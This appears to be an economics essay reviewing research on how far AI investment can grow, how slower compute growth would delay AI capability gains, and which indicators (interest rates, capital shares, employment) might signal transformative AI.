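Korinek and colleagues model the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do or speed up separately from how often people use AI for those tasks. They put the share at 14% and the usage rate at 10% in mid-2026, so AI plays a part in about 1.4% of all work. In their extreme scenario, these reach 50% and 60% by 2030, and AI plays a part in 30% of all work. If AI improved just as much but people used it no more often than in mid-2026, it would play a part in only 5%.

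The American public also seems to expect such a gap. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026. The median respondent thought that AI would match a skilled professional on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but that people would use it for only 40% of what it could do.

Construction time widens the gap further. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers a simple economy that turns all its output into new capital, but needs time to install it. The machines that start work today come from the output of an earlier, smaller economy, so growth is

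g = r × e^(−gL)

where r is the growth rate without any delay and L is the delay in years. If r is 18%, a one-year delay lowers growth to about 15%. If r is 100%, the same delay lowers it to 57%. So the faster an economy could grow in theory, the more it loses to building time.

### How long can AI spending keep doubling?

The five largest AI spenders are on course to invest $755 billion in 2026, about 2.4% of US GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter. That is almost double what they spent in 2025. If their spending kept doubling every year and GDP stayed the same, it would reach 19.2% of GDP in 2029 and 77% in 2031.

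Total US investment was 21.4% of GDP in 2025. Adding AI spending of 19% of GDP to other investment would bring the total to about 39%, close to the peak Korea reached in 1991 after some four decades. The Soviet Union took about seven years, and used force, to raise its investment share by 12 points. The AI boom would have to add 17 points in three years. AI spending could instead replace other investment, but that would leave very little for houses, roads and the power stations that data centres need. AI spending therefore can't keep doubling every year much beyond 2029.

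Spending would reach the ceiling later if it grew more slowly. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend 44% more in 2027, although none of them has published a forecast for that year. If spending kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 18% of GDP in 2032.

The ceiling is also higher if the whole world pays, because $755 billion is only about 0.7% of world output. If the world shared the cost evenly, it could keep doubling its spending for almost two years longer than the United States could alone.

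Once AI's share of output stops rising, spending on compute can grow only as fast as output does. The amount of compute grows somewhat faster, because chips get cheaper. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year:

| | Growth in compute bought, per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Spending doubles every year | 180% | 8 months |
| Constant share of output, output grows 3% | 44% | 23 months |
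| Constant share of output, output grows 15% | 61% | 17 months |
| Constant share of output, output grows 30% | 82% | 14 months |

Even explosive growth wouldn't make up for the loss of a rising share.

### What slower compute growth does to AI progress

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their abilities with a "time horizon". An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect this trend.

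They assume that the time horizon depends on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and better ideas may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithms end up improving at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows growth in the time horizon in two ways, through smaller training runs and slower research. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

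OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. If that relationship held and compute doubled only every 23 months, as in the second row of the table, the time horizon would also double about every 23 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used the same methods but very different amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute made the time horizon nearly three times as long, and this held fairly well over a range of about ten-thousandfold. The gains flattened slightly for the largest models. Two families are not much evidence, and the researchers inferred the time horizons of most of the models from other tests.

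The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these plans, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years, but by seven if the flattening in the test data is real.

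These delays depend on compute being what limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cuts progress by about 45%. AI researchers could change the result much more, because if they can find better algorithms without many more experiments, software could keep improving after chip spending levels off. The model rules this out by assumption.

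The model also leaves out the compute that companies use to serve customers. AI needs more chips as it does more work in the economy, so early commercial success could leave fewer for research, although it would also bring in money to buy more.

### A model in which the world should spend $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI development and economic growth together. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips and data centres, research on better chips and software, and ordinary capital. Better software makes each chip do more, so the model multiplies computing hardware by software efficiency to get "effective compute".

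The planner uses some of this compute to train larger models, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do. It uses the rest to run the models, which determines how many digital workers there are. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital then produce the next round of output. The planner chooses the path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

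Tasks in GATE are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest. Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. On these results, the economy would take off well before AI could do every task.

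The standard settings also gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, so they added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

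GATE puts the best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The five largest spenders actually invested $381 billion. The model's figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work even one year sooner would be worth a large part of that. Adding the limit on how much of the value developers can capture hardly changes the figure. If there is also a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, the best investment is still about 15% of output.

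Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, robots may be costly, people may be slow to believe in anything so unusual, or the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They conclude that the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

Past investment drives make investor timidity a less convincing explanation for why real AI investment falls short of GATE's. The world invests 25.8% of its output, so GATE's planner would have put almost all investment into AI in a single year. No country has ever redirected its investment that quickly. GATE does make building fast more expensive, but evidently not by enough to produce realistic behaviour. It also doesn't model robots separately, though physical work would require them. Its dates for fast growth are therefore probably too early,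 unless AI improves its own software much faster than the model allows.

### What investors seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter work in the other direction, starting with actual spending and asking how much more productive AI must have become for that spending to make sense.

Before the boom, the five companies invested about $155 billion a year. If that investment only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of their equipment wore out each year, they owned about $620 billion of capital. In the model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to how productive the capital is. So if AI made the sector 2.7 times as productive, the companies would want about $1,670 billion of capital.

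Reaching that level within four years costs $155 billion to replace the first year's wear, about $1.05 trillion to expand the stock, and about $1.25 trillion to replace wear on the larger stock over the other three years. The $2.45 trillion total matches what the companies spent or expect to spend from 2024 to 2027. Wachter and Wachter therefore conclude that companies are acting as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold.

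The estimate measures what managers believe, and they could be wrong. It also depends on a forecast for 2027. If spending stayed at its 2026 level that year, the estimate would be 2.4. If rivalry between the companies explained a third of their spending, it would be about 1.9. But some of the original $155 billion went to things like Amazon's warehouses, and correcting for that would raise the estimate.

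A 2.7-fold jump doesn't transform the economy by itself. It adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom. The paper's larger effects come from further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030. One more jump would bring the total gain in GDP to about 20%, and two would bring it to 58%. But Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so we can learn little from the spending data about how likely these outcomes are.

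The ceiling on investment also affects these forecasts. If companies could adjust at once, another jump in 2029 would make them want to invest $5.8 trillion that year, roughly a sixth of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter instead assume that companies close a third of the gap each year, which spreads out the cost but delays the growth.

The estimate for the years after 2030 is based on share prices. Dividends are about 1% of the value of large American companies, which suggests that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. That matches a 4% chance of another jump each year. The 7% is probably too high, because American companies also return a lot of cash through share buybacks, which the dividend figure leaves out.

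### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from their figures. It values capital at 3.5 years' output, as they do, and spreads the extra capital over the period from mid-2026 to the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
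| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Extra investment needed, share of output | about 2% | about 14% | about 50% |

The extreme scenario would thus require the economy to invest half of its output on top of the quarter or so that it would need to invest anyway. No country has ever come close to that. Korinek and colleagues don't model saving. Instead, they assume that the supply of capital rises by about 3% for every 1% rise in what it earns. They accept that five years of saving at past rates could not provide this much capital, but argue that companies can raise money for compute around the world and build it within a year or two.

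If the supply of capital rises by only 1% for each 1% rise in its return, the same AI raises GDP by 21% instead of 32%, and average wages end up 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. Even this case requires extra investment equal to about a third of output. If the country invested an extra 15% of output a year, it would have only about 16% more capital by 2030, and GDP would probably rise by less than 21%.

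So AI could reach the abilities in the extreme scenario by 2030 without the economy growing 15% that year. Growth could still be that fast if foreign savers paid for much of the capital, though not if their own countries were having the same boom. AI might also need far less capital than the model assumes, since the model treats a chip like any other machine.

### What interest rates suggest

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Faster growth also raises what new machines earn. If people confidently expect transformative AI, interest rates should therefore rise years before it arrives.

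How much interest rates rise depends on how likely people think a boom is. Suppose consumption growth might jump from 2% to 18% a year five years from now. The table shows how much the ten-year interest rate, after inflation, would rise today. As in Korinek and Suh's model, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Chance of the boom | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
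| 50% | 3.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 100% | 8 points | 16 points |

A 10% chance of transformative AI has little effect because savers still want money for the 90% chance that it doesn't arrive. The effect is also smaller if people reinvest heavily. In Korinek and Suh's model, households cut their consumption first, and after five years of 18% growth would consume only about a third more than otherwise.

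Wachter and Wachter also find a small effect. In their model, with moderate risk aversion, the possibility of further jumps raises safe interest rates by at most about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand on shares rises by up to 3 points. They add that faster growth makes government debt safer, which could lower its yields by 0.2 to 0.4 points and hide part of the rise in interest rates.

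Actual interest rates are somewhat high but not extraordinary. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid 2.7% in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. In July, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a set of indicators from a team that includes Trammell, rated ten-year rates as mild evidence of transformation. The previous version, from June, described them the same way but rated them neutral.

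Bond markets therefore seem to rule out a widespread belief among investors that explosive growth is nearly certain within ten years. They don't rule out a belief that it has a 10% chance, because the effect of that belief on interest rates would be hard to tell apart from the effect of heavy government borrowing. Investors could also be wrong about how likely explosive growth is.

### Should forecasts move earlier or later?

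Past investment drives give little reason to doubt that AI could become very capable before about 2029. Korea, Singapore and China kept investment well above the American share for years, so AI developers have room for a few more doublings. Forecasters who expect that AI can do most work by then shouldn't change their minds because of the ceiling on investment.

Forecasters should expect a lower chance of transformative AI each year once the share of output spent on compute stops rising. If every number of remaining compute doublings over a wide range is equally likely to be enough, the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year depends on how many doublings happen that year. A forecaster who gives each year of fast spending growth a 10% chance should give about 3.5% to each year after the share stops rising, if output grows by 3% a year. The forecast then has a cluster of probability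 in the next few years and a long tail after it. The drop would be smaller if AI takes over AI research and progress no longer depends on chips.

Forecasts should put the acceleration in growth later in almost every case. The Soviet and East Asian investment drives brought growth of 5% to 10% a year, even with plenty of spare workers. In Binder's typical case, where robots can do every job from the start, output grows by only about 17% a year during its first doubling, and growth passes 30% only during the second. So a forecaster who expects AI to be able to do all work by 2032 should probably not expect explosive growth before the later 2030s.

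### Signs to watch

The most direct test of self-reproducing capital is what Trammell and colleagues call the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of spending on a product that eventually goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a server maker pays 20 cents of each dollar in wages, keeps 20 cents as its return on capital and spends 60 cents on parts. If 70% of what the parts makers receive eventually goes to capital, that adds 42 cents, for a total of 62 cents, or 62%. At 100%, no part of the chain would need paid human work, and machines could make more machines on their own.

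The measure is flat or falling slightly for electronics, and the highest figure for any industry is below its peak from earlier in the century. High chip prices could push the measure up even without more automation.

Of the Stanford tracker's 12 indicators in July, six showed no evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Both were rising long before generative AI, and the test counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so they are weaker evidence than the "strong" label implies. Growth in output and productivity was still normal.

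Employment data give an early indication of whether AI is replacing workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) used payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since late 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages combined, the difference is small, and researchers disagree about how much of the decline among young workers is due to AI.

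| Sign | Latest reading | What would point to an earlier acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon and compute | grew together, 2019–2025 | the time horizon keeps its pace after compute slows |
| AI spending, share of US GDP | 2.4% in 2026 | total investment rises with it, including power and factories |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | flat or falling slightly | a steady rise that higher profit margins don't explain |
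| Electricity generation | slightly faster growth than usual | growth of several times the usual rate |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | somewhat high | a rise of several points without more government borrowing |
| Productivity growth | no break from recent levels | several years well above the old range |

The first sign of transformative AI would probably appear years before the last. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three scenarios barely differ until 2027, so ordinary GDP figures for that year will be almost no help in telling which one is coming true.
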